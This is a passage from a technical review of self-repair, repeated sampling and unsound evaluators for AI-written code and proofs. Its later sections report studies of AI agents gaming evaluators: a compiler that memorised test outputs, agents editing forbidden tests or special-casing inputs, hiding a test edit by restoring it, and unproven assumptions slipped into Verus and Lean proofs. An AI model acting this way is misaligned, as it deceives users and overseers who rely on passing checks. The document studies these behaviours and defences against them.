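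*Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026) tested ways of repairing programs that control robots. Retries with guidance chosen to suit the type of failure recovered 85.3% of 252 failures within five tries, compared with 68.3% for fresh attempts. But guidance for the wrong type of failure recovered 86.1%, and so did a fixed template that ignored the failure. The study is too small to show that the three kinds of guidance are equally good. If a fixed template works as well, though, the benefit comes from better instructions, which a user could have put in the first prompt.

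Cost can reverse a comparison even when repair succeeds more often. Dong and Shigida (2026), in *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning*, derive a simple criterion for choosing between methods. If one run of a method succeeds with probability p and costs c, and runs are independent, then a large budget goes furthest on the method with the highest value of

−ln(1 − p) / c.

Suppose a fresh attempt succeeds 20% of the time and costs 1 cent, while an agent's run of repeated repairs succeeds 50% of the time and costs 4 cents. Fresh attempts are then the better use of 4 cents, because at least one of four independent attempts succeeds 59% of the time.

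Dong and Shigida tested this on 216 competitive programming problems with a limit of $2 per problem. At every level of difficulty, independent attempts solved more problems than an agent that could run and debug its code. In some of its failures, the agent kept making small changes to the same wrong strategy, which resembles anchoring. The scoring may have favoured the independent attempts, since a problem counted as solved if the official judge accepted any of them, while each agent run appears to have ended in one answer. The problems are also self-contained. In a large project, a single call to a model can't search the files, so independent single-call attempts may not be an option.

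### Reports that help to repair proofs

A failed test supplies a concrete input and a wrong output, but a failed proof often produces only a message such as "invariant not satisfied at end of loop body", which doesn't show whether the invariant is false or just too weak. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers on self-improving AI systems, concludes that refinement is only as good as the feedback it receives. If so, more informative failure reports would help more with repairing failed proofs than with repairing failed tests.

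Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors*, give the example of a program that sets a variable a to 0, then counts j from 1 to m in a loop, adding 1 to a or subtracting 1 on each pass. The task is to prove that a ends between −m and m. The proof needs an invariant that holds before the loop starts, still holds after each pass and implies the result when the loop ends.

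GPT-4o proposed the invariant that a always lies between −(j − 1) and j − 1 and that j is at least 1. Both statements are true, but they don't imply the result. The loop ends when j is greater than m, but the invariant doesn't guarantee that j is then exactly m + 1. It allows j to be m + 10, for example, and a could then be far out of range.

Feedback without detail can make a model's answer worse. When the model was told only that its invariants were correct but insufficient, it replaced the good one with "a lies between −m and m". That does not always hold after a pass through the loop, because if a is already m, adding 1 takes it out of range.

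The researchers' tool, LORIS, produces a more useful report in four steps:

1. The model writes out, in English, why it thinks its invariants are enough.
2. A language model translates each step of that argument into a logical implication.
3. A solver checks each implication separately.
4. The model receives the first false step and the reason it is false, and proposes new invariants.

In the example, the argument included the claim that j equals m + 1 when the loop ends. Written as an implication, the claim is "if j > m, then j = m + 1", which is false for m = 5 and j = 7. Given this counterexample, the model added the missing condition, j ≤ m + 1, and the proof succeeded. An error in the translation can only mislead the search, since a separate verifier checks the invariants.

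With GPT-4.1, LORIS solved 445 of 460 small C programs in at least one of five runs, and 93.1% of all runs succeeded. Two earlier tools that use counterexamples as feedback succeeded in about 85% of runs under the same time and token limits. On average across five models, 72.9% of the feedback steps brought the invariants closer to the correct ones, measured by shared clauses. For 140 of the programs, GPT-4.1 failed on its first try in all five runs and succeeded only after feedback. Li, Yan and colleagues credit the feedback for these successes, but they did not compare it with the same number of fresh attempts, so some of the 140 may have needed only more tries.

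Another experiment partly separates the value of the report from the value of the failed attempt. *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents RAINFALL, which proves that loops finish. It prompts a model for a ranking function, a quantity that falls on every pass and can't fall forever. One example is a loop that runs while x is positive, and on each pass subtracts y from x and then adds 1 to y. While y is negative, x grows, so x alone isn't a ranking function. A valid answer has two phases. In the first, −y falls until y is positive, and in the second, x falls.

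The model proposed −y followed by x − 2. The verifier returned the counterexample x = 1, y = 1, where both quantities are negative but the loop has another iteration to run. In response, the model changed x − 2 to x, and the proof passed.

RAINFALL's creators varied the content of the retry prompt on 170 programs, using DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and at most six queries for each.

| What the model received after a failure | Programs solved |
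|---|---|
| No retry | 145 |
| The failed attempt and the fact that it failed | 155 |
| The verifier's diagnosis, without the failed attempt | 159 |
| The verifier's diagnosis and the failed attempt | 161 |

Adding the diagnosis led to six more solved programs. Including the failed attempt did no visible harm, although it had greatly hurt the results of Verma's small models. The differences are small, and there was no test of retrying with the original prompt alone. The complete system did about as well with other leading models of 2026, solving 163 programs with GPT-5.5 and 160 with Claude Opus 4.7.

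Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, rarely gives usable counterexamples, so *ExVerus* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) creates its own. For a function that finds the largest item in an array, Verus turned the proof into 7,083 lines of logic, and its solver returned "unknown". ExVerus instead prompts a language model to restate the failing condition as a small problem about the program's own variables, for instance by assuming the array has only two items. The solver then finds a short counterexample, such as an array of two −1s with the running maximum at 0.

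The counterexample may be spurious because a language model wrote the small problem. For loop invariants, ExVerus checks it by running Verus on a single pass of the loop, starting from the counterexample's state. The language model then classifies that state as reachable or unreachable by the program. If it is reachable, the invariant is false and needs replacing; otherwise, the invariant is too weak and needs strengthening. The model generates five changes of that kind, and the best one goes into the next round.

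The paper's headline comparison is with AutoVerus, an older tool that suffers from changes in Verus since its release. A fairer baseline is a plain loop that returns Verus's error message to the same model. Adding up the results from four sets of problems, 309 in total, gives these numbers of verified programs:

| Model | Error message only | With unchecked counterexamples | Full ExVerus |
|---|---|---|---|
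| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 213 | 214 | 229 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 148 | 167 | 179 |

For the stronger model, unchecked counterexamples added almost nothing, and the gain came only when the rest of the system was added. Part of that gain may come from extra sampling, because full ExVerus generates five candidates per round. A language model can also repeat its mistake after being given a counterexample, unlike the solver in counterexample-guided synthesis.

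ExVerus also offers rare evidence on the progress rule. To choose among its five candidates, it counts how many known counterexamples each one blocks, meaning that they no longer break the invariant. In a test on 187 proofs, each with one faulty invariant, 64% of the candidates that blocked at least one counterexample passed Verus, as did 32 of the 83 (39%) that blocked none. A proof that passes has no broken invariant left, so the count must have missed something in those 32 cases. The count was useful for ranking candidates, but a rule that discarded every candidate with a count of zero would have rejected 32 finished proofs.

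## Why repeated attempts weaken a passing result

Sampling, evolutionary search and repair all submit programs to the same evaluator until one passes. This does no harm if the evaluator is sound. But most evaluators in use are test suites, which are unsound, so each extra attempt gives a wrong program another chance to pass.

### The first program to pass

Suppose each attempt at a task has probability p of producing a right program that passes and probability q of producing a wrong program that passes. Otherwise the program fails. The attempts are independent, and the user accepts the first program that passes.

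For a right program to be the first to pass, on attempt k, the k − 1 attempts before it must all fail. The probability of this is (1 − p − q)^(k − 1) × p. Adding up these probabilities for the first n attempts gives

P(the user accepts a right program within n attempts) = p/(p + q) × [1 − (1 − p − q)^n].

The part in square brackets is the probability that anything passes within n attempts. Dividing by it gives the probability that an accepted program is right:

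P(right, given a pass) = p/(p + q).

As the number of attempts grows, the chance that at least one program passes approaches 1, but the chance that the accepted program is right stays the same as if it had passed on the first attempt.

That result is for one task. When tasks vary in difficulty, more attempts make accepted programs less reliable on average. Suppose q = 0.01 for all of a user's tasks, but p = 0.5 for the easy half and p = 0.001 for the hard half.

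| Attempts allowed per task | Tasks with a right program accepted | Tasks with a wrong program accepted | Accepted programs that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 1% | 96% |
| 10 | 49% | 6% | 90% |
| 100 | 52% | 31% | 62% |
| 1,000 | 54% | 46% | 54% |

Ten attempts are enough for nearly all the easy tasks. Almost every later pass is on a hard task, where 10 out of 11 passing programs are wrong. Going from 10 attempts to 1,000 therefore produces correct programs for another 4% of the tasks and wrong programs for another 41%. If a task first gets a passing program on the 300th attempt, the task is probably hard and the program is probably wrong.

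With a sound evaluator, q is 0 and p/(p + q) is 1, so every accepted program would be right, and a thousand attempts would solve 63% of the hard tasks. If q is above 0, a pass is reliable only when q is small compared with p, including on the hardest tasks. For example, if an evaluator wrongly passes one attempt in 10,000, half of the accepted programs would be wrong on a task where only one attempt in 10,000 is right.

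False negatives are also more harmful when the evaluator is unsound. Tests that reject half of all correct programs halve p and leave q unchanged, so on the hard tasks the share of accepted programs that are correct falls from 9% to under 5%. With a sound evaluator, the user would only need more attempts.

Each repair step depends on earlier failures, so p and q can change from round to round. A failure report raises p if it helps the generator find the fault, but raises q if it helps the generator satisfy one particular test without finding the fault.

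### Patches that passed and were wrong

Researchers in automated repair ran into this problem long before language models could write useful patches. They call a patch *overfitting* if it passes the tests that guided the search but doesn't generalize beyond them.

*An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) re-examined the published patches of GenProg, AE (a later tool) and RSRepair (the version of GenProg that makes random changes).

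| Tool | Bugs reported as fixed | Bugs with a patch that really passed the tests | Bugs with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 of 105 | 18 | 2 |
| AE | 54 of 105 | 27 | 3 |
| RSRepair | 24 of 24 | 10 | 2 |

More than half of the reported fixes did not work, and were reported as fixes only because the tools' creators had made errors in checking them. Some tests checked only whether the program signalled a normal exit, so a program that printed a wrong answer could pass.

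Of the 110 GenProg patches that really passed, 104 were equivalent to deleting code or making a function or the whole program stop early. If a feature crashes and few tests use it, deleting it is an easy way to pass. Some of these patches removed security checks or introduced new vulnerabilities. To show how little the searches had achieved, Qi and colleagues built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality. It found passing patches for 27 bugs and correct ones for 3, at least as many as any of the other tools.

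Deletions kept q well above zero, while for most bugs p was zero or close to it. Another research project had defined a larger set of possible patches, which included correct ones for 20 of the 105 bugs. GenProg could make only 3 of those correct patches. Qi and colleagues corrected and extended the tests, then reran GenProg on the bugs it had patched wrongly. It produced no patches, because the better tests rejected its earlier wrong patches and it found no correct ones to replace them. Prophet, a better generator that learned from human patches which changes tend to be correct, did produce correct patches for 14 of the bugs.

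In *Is the Cure Worse than the Disease?*, Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015) pointed out that earlier evaluations had judged repairs with the same tests that guided them. They judged patches with a second, independent test suite. They found that, for programs that already passed most tests, the repair tools were as likely to break tests as to fix them. Novice programmers also wrote overfitting patches, and the tools did no worse than the novices. So a patch can overfit even when nobody intends to game the tests.

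*Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (2017) reports the effect of adding automatically generated tests to the search for patches to 224 real Java bugs. The extra tests often led to different patches but did not effectively turn wrong patches into correct ones. This is likely because a tool can easily generate new inputs but has no reliable source for the correct outputs, since the only program it can run is the faulty one.

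### Language models with large budgets

Language models made it practical to generate thousands of programs for one task. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured how much this helps. They distinguished *coverage*, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves, from *precision*, how often one can identify the correct attempts.

On SWE-bench Lite, a subset of SWE-bench, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct's coverage rose from 15.9% with one attempt per problem to 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt. But the 56% depends on checking all 250 patches per problem against the official tests. A programmer with an unsolved problem doesn't have those tests, because developers usually write them along with the fix. The 56% also includes any wrong patches that passed.

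Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the problems had *flaky* tests, which could give different verdicts on the same patch. In two cases, the verdict could depend on the arbitrary order in which Python stores the items of a set, so some patches passed only on lucky runs. Repeated attempts make a lucky pass more likely. If a wrong patch passes in 1% of runs, submitting it 250 times gives it a 92% chance of passing at least once.

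The tests also rejected solutions known to be correct for 35 of 122 programming-contest problems, which lowers p.

The results on mathematics show that extra coverage helps little without a good evaluator. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, going from 100 attempts to 10,000 raised coverage on a set of word problems from 82.9% to 98.4%. Brown and colleagues then tried to pick the right answer by taking the most common one, using a second model to score the answers, and combining the two. The method that gained most from the extra attempts raised the share of problems answered correctly only from 40.5% to 41.4%. When the task was writing formal proofs in Lean, the proof checker could identify the valid ones, so the user got the full benefit of the extra coverage.

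*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured the effect of false positives using HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of problems that have extended versions with many more tests. The original tests served as the evaluator, and a program counted as correct only if it also passed the extended tests. Each model wrote at least 200 programs per HumanEval problem and 50 per MBPP problem.

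With unlimited attempts, a model's accuracy approaches the average of p/(p + q) across the problems. This limit was lower for weaker models. For several of them it was below GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy, so no number of attempts would let them match it.

The wrong programs contained ordinary mistakes. One was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also rounded them down to whole numbers. The original tests missed this because they contained only whole numbers. Another sorted number words such as "three" and "one" but dropped repeated words.

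Stroebl and colleagues also fitted a model with two kinds of task, easy and hard, to Llama 3.1 8B's results on HumanEval. In the fitted model, 58% of tasks are easy, and the generator writes a correct program in 87% of its attempts at them. The other 42% are hard, and it succeeds in 13% of attempts. The tests in the model pass every correct program and a quarter of the incorrect ones.

| | p | q | Accepted programs that are right |
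|---|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 0.87 | 0.13 × 0.25 ≈ 0.03 | 96% |
| Hard tasks | 0.13 | 0.87 × 0.25 ≈ 0.22 | 37% |

Across all tasks, these figures imply that 84% of accepted programs are correct if the user allows one attempt, and 72% if the user sets no limit.

These models are old, and the problems are only a few lines long. The extended tests can also miss errors, in which case the true ceilings are lower. Newer models have a higher p on the same problems, but people give them harder problems, and the formula applies to those too.

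### When to stop

If a wrong program is worse than no program, a user should sometimes stop before the budget runs out, even if attempts are free. Stroebl and colleagues gave each accepted correct program a value of 1 and each accepted wrong one a penalty. When the penalty was 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they plotted, which came from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. When the penalty was high enough, making no attempts was best.

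Another attempt is worth making if p times the value of a right program is greater than q times the harm from a wrong one. On the hard tasks in the fitted model, p/q is about 0.6, so the user should stop if the harm is more than 0.6 times the value. The user can't see which tasks are hard, so they have to judge from the number of failures so far.

A user with many tasks can also use this evidence to decide which to try next. Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026), in *More Bang for the Buck*, propose making one attempt at each unsolved task in turn and dropping a task as soon as an attempt passes. They prove that this order yields the highest average number of correct programs for a given budget if attempts are independent and the evaluator's false positive and false negative rates add up to less than 1.

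In the mix of easy and hard tasks above, one attempt at each of 1,000 tasks would produce about 250 passing programs that are right and 10 that are wrong. If the user instead retried each task until a program passed, the same 1,000 attempts would produce about 12 that are right and 10 that are wrong, because most of the attempts would go to hard tasks.

This order finds correct programs sooner but doesn't raise the maximum share of problems solved. Meir and colleagues simulated an evaluator with 5% false positives and 5% false negatives on HumanEval. After an average of five attempts per problem, both orders had truly solved about 84% of the problems. With a perfect evaluator, taking the problems in turn had solved 88% after the same number of attempts.

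### What a thousand passed tests guarantee

A user rarely knows q, which depends on the generator as well as the tests. But if the tests are a random sample of the inputs the program will receive, the user can still bound how often an accepted program fails.

A program's failure rate, ε, is the probability that it gives a wrong answer on a random input. If the generator finished the program before anyone drew the tests, the program passes n independent random tests with probability (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn). This is at most 5% when εn is at least ln 20, or about 3. So a user who sees the program pass 1,000 tests can conclude, at 95% confidence, that its failure rate is below 0.3%.

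Now suppose the generator could submit any of M programs. Each one with a failure rate of at least ε has at most an e^(−εn) chance of passing, so the chance that at least one of them passes is at most M × e^(−εn). Setting this to 5% gives the bound

ε = ln(20M)/n.

| How the program was chosen | M | Bound on the failure rate after 1,000 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed before the tests | 1 | 0.3% |
| Picked from a million candidates | 1,000,000 | 1.7% |
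| Result of 20 repair rounds that each reveal 10 bits | 2^200 | 14% |

The bound in the last row has to cover 2^200 possible final programs, although the generator writes only about 20. This is because each program depends on the evaluator's earlier reports, which depend on the tests. A 10-bit report can take 1,024 different values, roughly enough to identify one failing test out of 1,000, so twenty reports could lead to any of 1,024^20, or 2^200, final programs.

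The bound therefore rises far more with detailed feedback than with repetition. A million attempts that each return only "fail" raise it to 1.7%, while 20 detailed reports raise it to 14%. A report that includes the failing input and the expected answer usually reveals more than 10 bits. If the generator can read all the tests, passing them guarantees nothing, since a program could store the answers.

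The 14% is a worst case. It allows for a generator that uses every report only to fit the tests, without identifying the fault, and most repairs are probably better than that.

The calculation rests on these assumptions:

- The user draws the tests independently, from the same distribution as the inputs the program will receive in use. Tests that a programmer picked by hand don't qualify, and the bound doesn't cover inputs that an attacker picks.
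- The expected answers are right, and the program always behaves the same way on the same input.
- The generator learns about the tests only through the reports counted in M.

Even when all of these hold, a low failure rate may not be low enough. A program that does something disastrous on one input in a million will pass 1,000 random tests 99.9% of the time. The 95% figure also describes the whole procedure, not the accepted programs. At most 5% of searches end with a program whose failure rate exceeds the bound, but if correct programs are very rare, those searches may still produce most of the programs that pass.

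The user can restore the original 0.3% bound by drawing 1,000 new held-out tests after the generator has finished and running the final program on them once. Because the program was fixed before these tests were drawn, M is 1 however many repairs came before. Without fresh tests, the user would need about 47,000 tests during the repair to get the same guarantee.

The held-out tests keep this power only if the generator doesn't learn from them. If a program fails and the user asks for another, revealing only that the last one failed, the tests lose little power. With ten submissions, the bound rises from 0.3% to 0.5%. If the user sends back the details of each failure, the held-out tests become visible tests.

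### SpecBench

Agents that write large programs can usually read the tests they work with, so passing those tests guarantees little. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, May 2026) measures how much worse such programs do on tests the agents never see. The benchmark has 30 tasks, from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000.

For each task, the agent receives an English specification, some starter code and an average of 59 visible tests, most of which check one feature at a time. Another 93 tests, on average, are held out and combine features as a real user would. In the SQL database task, for example, visible tests cover joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, and a held-out test does all three in one query. The specification warns that users will combine features, and a reference program passes both sets of tests, so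 passing them all is possible.

Zhao and colleagues ran Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and the open-source agent OpenCode with several other models. They combined each agent with three search strategies:

- *Linear* revises one program again and again and returns the last version.
- *Autoresearch* also revises one program, but keeps the version with the best visible score.
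- *AIDE* grows a tree of programs and continues from the most promising one.

Visible scores were close to perfect for nearly every combination of agent and strategy, while held-out scores varied widely. With Claude Code, the gap between the two was 43 to 48 percentage points under all three strategies. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but none eliminated them. The best search strategy for one agent could be the worst for another.

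The gap also grew with the size of the reference program. The abstract gives the growth as 28 points for every tenfold increase in size. The body of the paper gives 27 points and specifies that this is for the 90th percentile, the level that only the worst tenth of runs exceed. The average gap grew too, but this figure describes bad runs, not typical ones. The fit has an R² of 0.21, so size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation. The difference is clearer in the largest gaps, which reached 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines.

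Giving the agents more steps did not reliably help. The typical gap never disappeared, and the worst gaps often grew. In an earlier study by the same group, included as an appendix, agents spent up to 100 steps speeding up small programs for graphics chips. The visible score measured only the speed of the small program, while the real goal was to train a whole AI model faster. The difference between the success rates on these two measures grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100.

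One run shows how selection can produce this result. Codex was writing a C compiler, with AIDE choosing among its programs. Codex produced a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. Later it ran the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler on the same machine, and stored their outputs in a table of 2,900 lines. The new program looked up its input in the table and produced code that printed the stored answer. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. AIDE selected it over the genuine compiler because its visible score was higher.

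### How much of the gap is gaming?

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, meaning optimising the test score at the expense of the user's goal. They argue that the held-out tests add no new requirements, so a program that met the specification would pass both sets. That is true, but a program can also fail to meet a specification because the task is hard. Combining features is usually harder than building each separately, so an honest programmer who ran out of time would probably leave a gap too. Even the genuine compiler had a gap of 10 points.

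Zhao and colleagues' inspection of the programs suggests that most of the gap is ordinary failure. Deliberate exploits like the memorising compiler were rare. More commonly, an agent wrote separate code for each database feature, and the pieces could not share information. One such database passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones, and they accept that the agent was not deliberately hacking.

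Another experiment added tests of combined features to the visible set. This should have shrunk the gap if the agents neglected combinations only because no visible test required them. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the SQL database, but that task has only 11 held-out tests, so the change amounts to about three tests. The gap grew by 25 points on the C compiler and barely moved on several other tasks. Zhao and colleagues conclude that some combinations are simply hard to get right.

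Some of the gap comes from requirements that the visible tests seem to omit. Of the 299 held-out tests for the C compiler, 61 check that it rejects invalid programs, while the visible tests cover features of valid ones. A compiler that handled every valid program correctly but never reported an error would have a gap of about 20 points. A 186,000-line compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision for another project scored 97.8% on the visible tests and 83.3% on the held-out ones, and nearly all of the difference came from accepting invalid programs. Nobody had tuned this compiler to SpecBench, and it had passed a standard suite of over 900 test programs.

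The cause makes no difference to a user deciding whether to trust a pass, because a program that can't combine its features is as much a false positive as one that memorised the answers. The cause does affect the remedy. Better models and more representative visible tests should reduce integration failures, but an agent that looks for shortcuts can still look for them in better tests.

A control experiment could separate the two causes by having some agents write programs from the specification alone, then scoring those programs on both the visible and held-out tests. The gap between the two scores would show how much harder the held-out tests are. Any additional gap among agents that could see the visible tests would come from fitting their programs to those tests. Zhao and colleagues don't report such a comparison, so their figures measure how far visible scores overstate quality, but not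 how often agents cheat.

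## Gaming the evaluator and the defences against it

Premise 3 fails if the generator can affect the verdict other than through the program it submits. A coding agent can often do this when it works on the same machine as its tests. *Evaluator gaming* means passing by exploiting the evaluator or the specification instead of doing what the user intended. When the verdict is a training reward, researchers call this reward hacking.

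### Four ways to an unearned pass

Suppose the task is again to write a function f that returns the larger of two whole numbers.

| What the generator does | Example | Premise that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits a weak specification | The specification requires only that the result be at least x and at least y, and the program returns x² + y² | 1 |
| Fits the visible tests | The program stores the right answers for the three inputs in the test suite | 2 |
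| Interferes with the evaluator | The agent changes the expected answers in the test file to match a wrong program | 3 |
| Assumes what it had to prove | The proof takes it as given that the program meets its specification | 2 |

Interference is the only route that breaks premise 3, so moving the evaluator to a locked machine leaves the other routes open. An assumption inside a proof is part of the text that the generator submits, so it is not interference, though it may look like it. A verifier that accepts the assumption is an unsound evaluator, because it has passed a program that nobody proved correct.

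Agents also look for the answer elsewhere, for instance in a project's later history or on the web. The harm depends on what they find and on what the user wants. If an agent finds the expected answers to the held-out tests, it can fit a program to them, and those tests are no longer held out. If it copies a correct f from a website, a user who only needs the function loses nothing. But a researcher measuring the agent's ability, or a company training it, wants a program that the agent worked out itself. No test of the finished program can check that, so premise 1 fails for them.

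A false positive can come from an accidental error that the evaluator misses or from a generator that games the evaluator. For accidental errors, the rate in earlier programs is a reasonable estimate for the next one. Past rates are a less reliable guide to gaming, because a generator that looks for gaps in the evaluator will find more of them as it becomes more capable, and it gains most from finding them when it can't do the task.

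Telling the two apart usually takes more than the finished program. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, bugs to fix along with a test that contradicted another test. In 9 of 12 runs under instructions that didn't forbid it, the model edited the contradictory test and declared the task done. It told the user about the edit in all nine runs, in one case describing it as a typo it had fixed. Judged by its actions alone, it would have appeared to tamper with the evaluator and then claim success.

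### Tasks that only cheating can pass

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, built tasks that no program should pass if it follows the task description, so they did not have to judge each pass. They had a language model alter tests from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming-contest problems, so that the tests contradicted the description. A "one-off" alteration changes one expected answer, and a "conflicting" alteration adds a second test for the same input with a different answer.

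The agents had instructions to prioritize the description, to stop and explain if a test was flawed, and never to modify the tests. They could still read and edit the test files and make up to ten submissions with feedback, but any pass counted as cheating.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 passed 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% and OpenAI's o3 passed 49%. All three are 2025 models. The Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated mostly by editing the tests. The OpenAI models also wrote special cases for the tested inputs, changed how the program compares values, or made a function's answer depend on what had happened earlier in the run.

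Some of these passes may not have been cheating. Zhong and colleagues kept an altered SWE-bench task only if both the unrepaired program and the project's own fix failed it, but this doesn't show that every passing program violates the description. In one of their examples, an error message should name a missing attribute and not the property that looked it up. The altered tests require a message that matches both names, so a message that mentioned both would pass, and many users would be happy with it. It is also unclear whether passing a one-off test in a large project is cheating, since an agent may reasonably take a precise test as better evidence of what the developers want than a vague description. However, more than 79% of the Claude and Qwen cheats on conflicting SWE-bench tasks consisted mainly of editing tests, which the instructions had forbidden, so those are violations regardless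 of any doubts about the task.

The setting had a large effect on the rates.

| Change | Model | Tasks | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict instructions replace loose ones | GPT-5 | Conflicting LiveCodeBench | 92% | 1% |
| Strict instructions replace loose ones | GPT-5 | Conflicting SWE-bench | 66% | 54% |
| Strict instructions replace loose ones | Claude Opus 4.1 | Conflicting SWE-bench | 55% | 50% |
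| Option to stop and flag the task for a human | GPT-5 | Conflicting SWE-bench | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop and flag the task for a human | o3 | Conflicting SWE-bench | 49% | 12% |
| Several submissions with feedback, instead of one | Average of all models | Conflicting SWE-bench | 33% | 38% |

Strict instructions nearly eliminated GPT-5's cheating on short problems but reduced it only modestly on large projects. Giving the model the option to flag a task reduced cheating on large projects much more, though it helped far less with Claude Opus 4.1. The option probably worked partly because agents without it had to keep submitting until they passed or ran out of turns.

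Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, because agents can't write special cases for tests they have never seen, but the agents also solved fewer ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only restored that performance and stopped agents from editing them, but agents could still write special cases. Read-only tests therefore protect premise 3 but leave premise 2 as weak as before.

### Newer models, and a record they cannot edit

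A year later, Ghosh ran three Claude 5.5 models on the LiveCodeBench half of ImpossibleBench. Each agent worked in a sealed container without a network connection, and a program outside the container signed a record of every command. Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated most, passing 39 of 90 one-off tasks (43%), while Opus 5.5, the strongest of the three, passed 5 of 90 and Haiku 5.5 passed 2 of 60. None passed a conflicting task. All the cheats were special cases that made the program agree with the altered test. The scaffold differed from the one used for the main 2025 results, so comparing the rates doesn't show whether models have improved.

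Adding one sentence to Sonnet's instructions greatly reduced its cheating on the same 60 one-off tasks.

| Added sentence | Tasks passed by cheating |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| An AI reviewer will read the full transcript to check for cheating | 8 |
| A person will review the work | 6 |
| The session is recorded | 6 |
| Do not special-case tests | 1 |

Sonnet's success on 30 unaltered tasks hardly changed, but with so few tasks only a large drop would have shown. The most effective sentence doesn't mention an observer, so fear of getting caught can't be the whole explanation. Ghosh also tested whether a warning just moves the cheating somewhere else. He told Sonnet that its session was recorded and gave it a second command line, which he falsely described as private. Sonnet cheated on 4 of the 60 tasks, and never through the private channel. The experiment would probably have detected a return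 to the original rate, but it had only a 41% chance of detecting an increase half that large.

In 52 cheats by Sonnet and Opus, neither model mentioned the special case while working. When Ghosh asked for a final report to the user after the task, the models named the special case in all 55 cheats he examined, including three by Haiku. Asking directly is therefore an easy check, at least on models that have not been trained to give reassuring answers to the question.

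A language model acting as judge caught all 55 cheats, while fixed rules applied to the signed record caught 27. The judge was itself Sonnet 5.5, and the programs were short, which made the cheats easy to see. Cheats are harder to catch in larger tasks. Zhong and colleagues found that language-model monitors caught 86% to 89% of cheats on LiveCodeBench but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench.

Comparing the test files before and after a run doesn't catch every cheat. In three runs, Sonnet disabled the altered test, ran the suite and then restored the test, so the edit appears only in the record of commands. In 16 of the 55 cheats, the agent wrote the special case into its first version, before running any test, so an evaluator that watched only agents that seemed stuck would have missed them. Nor did cheats follow longer runs of failure than honest attempts did. The evidence comes from a single-author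 preprint that tested one company's models on single-function tasks, so it doesn't establish how agents behave in large projects.

### When "verified" is not enough

A verifier checks a proof given everything the file assumes, and the generator writes part of that file, so it may be able to game the verifier by adding assumptions. Otherwise, a proof should make gaming pointless, because a program with a valid proof meets its specification however it was produced.

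Verus, like other practical verifiers, has commands that declare a fact without proving it. Programmers need them for facts about hardware or outside libraries that the verifier can't examine. If an agent uses one to declare what it was asked to prove, Verus still reports no errors. *TLA-Verus*, by Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues (2026), has agents prove properties of distributed systems in Verus, and accepts a proof only after two further checks. The first compares the structure of the submitted file with the original and requires everything that defines the problem to be identical, so the agent can add material for its proof but can't delete or alter the task. The second rejects any fact declared without proof that wasn't declared that way in the original file, even if the agent has given the declaration a new name.

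*Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) reports two kinds of cheating by language models, especially small ones, when they write Verus proofs. Most often, the model changed the specification. Some models also used a loop that never ends, which older versions of Verus accepted because a program that never returns can't return a wrong answer. The Verus developers closed that gap by requiring evidence that every loop finishes.

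In Vero, the benchmark of whole repositories in Lean, Ye and colleagues mark the places that an agent may fill in. The grader copies only the text in those places into a fresh copy of the repository. This discards anything else the agent altered, so the grader doesn't need to search for changes to the task. It then compiles the result, lists the axioms behind each theorem, and accepts only the three standard ones, plus any that a benchmark author has approved by name.

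An approved list of axioms is safer than a list of banned commands. A ban stops only the tricks somebody thought of, whereas an approved list rejects any proof that depends on an axiom not on it, even if nobody knows what the axiom does. It also rejects some legitimate proofs. Ye and colleagues report 368 rejections at this step, mostly because agents had run a large calculation as compiled code, which Lean permits but its kernel doesn't check. On a repository for the Base58 text encoding, the best agent lost 28 of 53 specifications this way, and at least one of the claims it had checked with compiled code was true. These rejections are mostly false negatives, and counting them as attempts to cheat would exaggerate how often agents game proofs.

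An agent can cheat without adding an axiom by changing what a symbol in the specification means, for instance by making "less than or equal to" hold between any two numbers. The theorem is then valid but worthless. To catch this, Ye and colleagues screen new definitions with fixed rules and have a language model judge the doubtful cases.

The most serious trick turned up during development of a task on shortest paths. A submission contained two versions of the required function. One was defined as whatever answer the specification calls for, so the proofs about it succeeded automatically. The compiled program ran the other, an ordinary algorithm that nobody had proved correct. Its output matched the reference program's on all 20,440 generated graphs, so testing would not have exposed the substitution. A stronger specification would not have helped either. The grader now rejects any submission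 that uses the language feature that allows this substitution.

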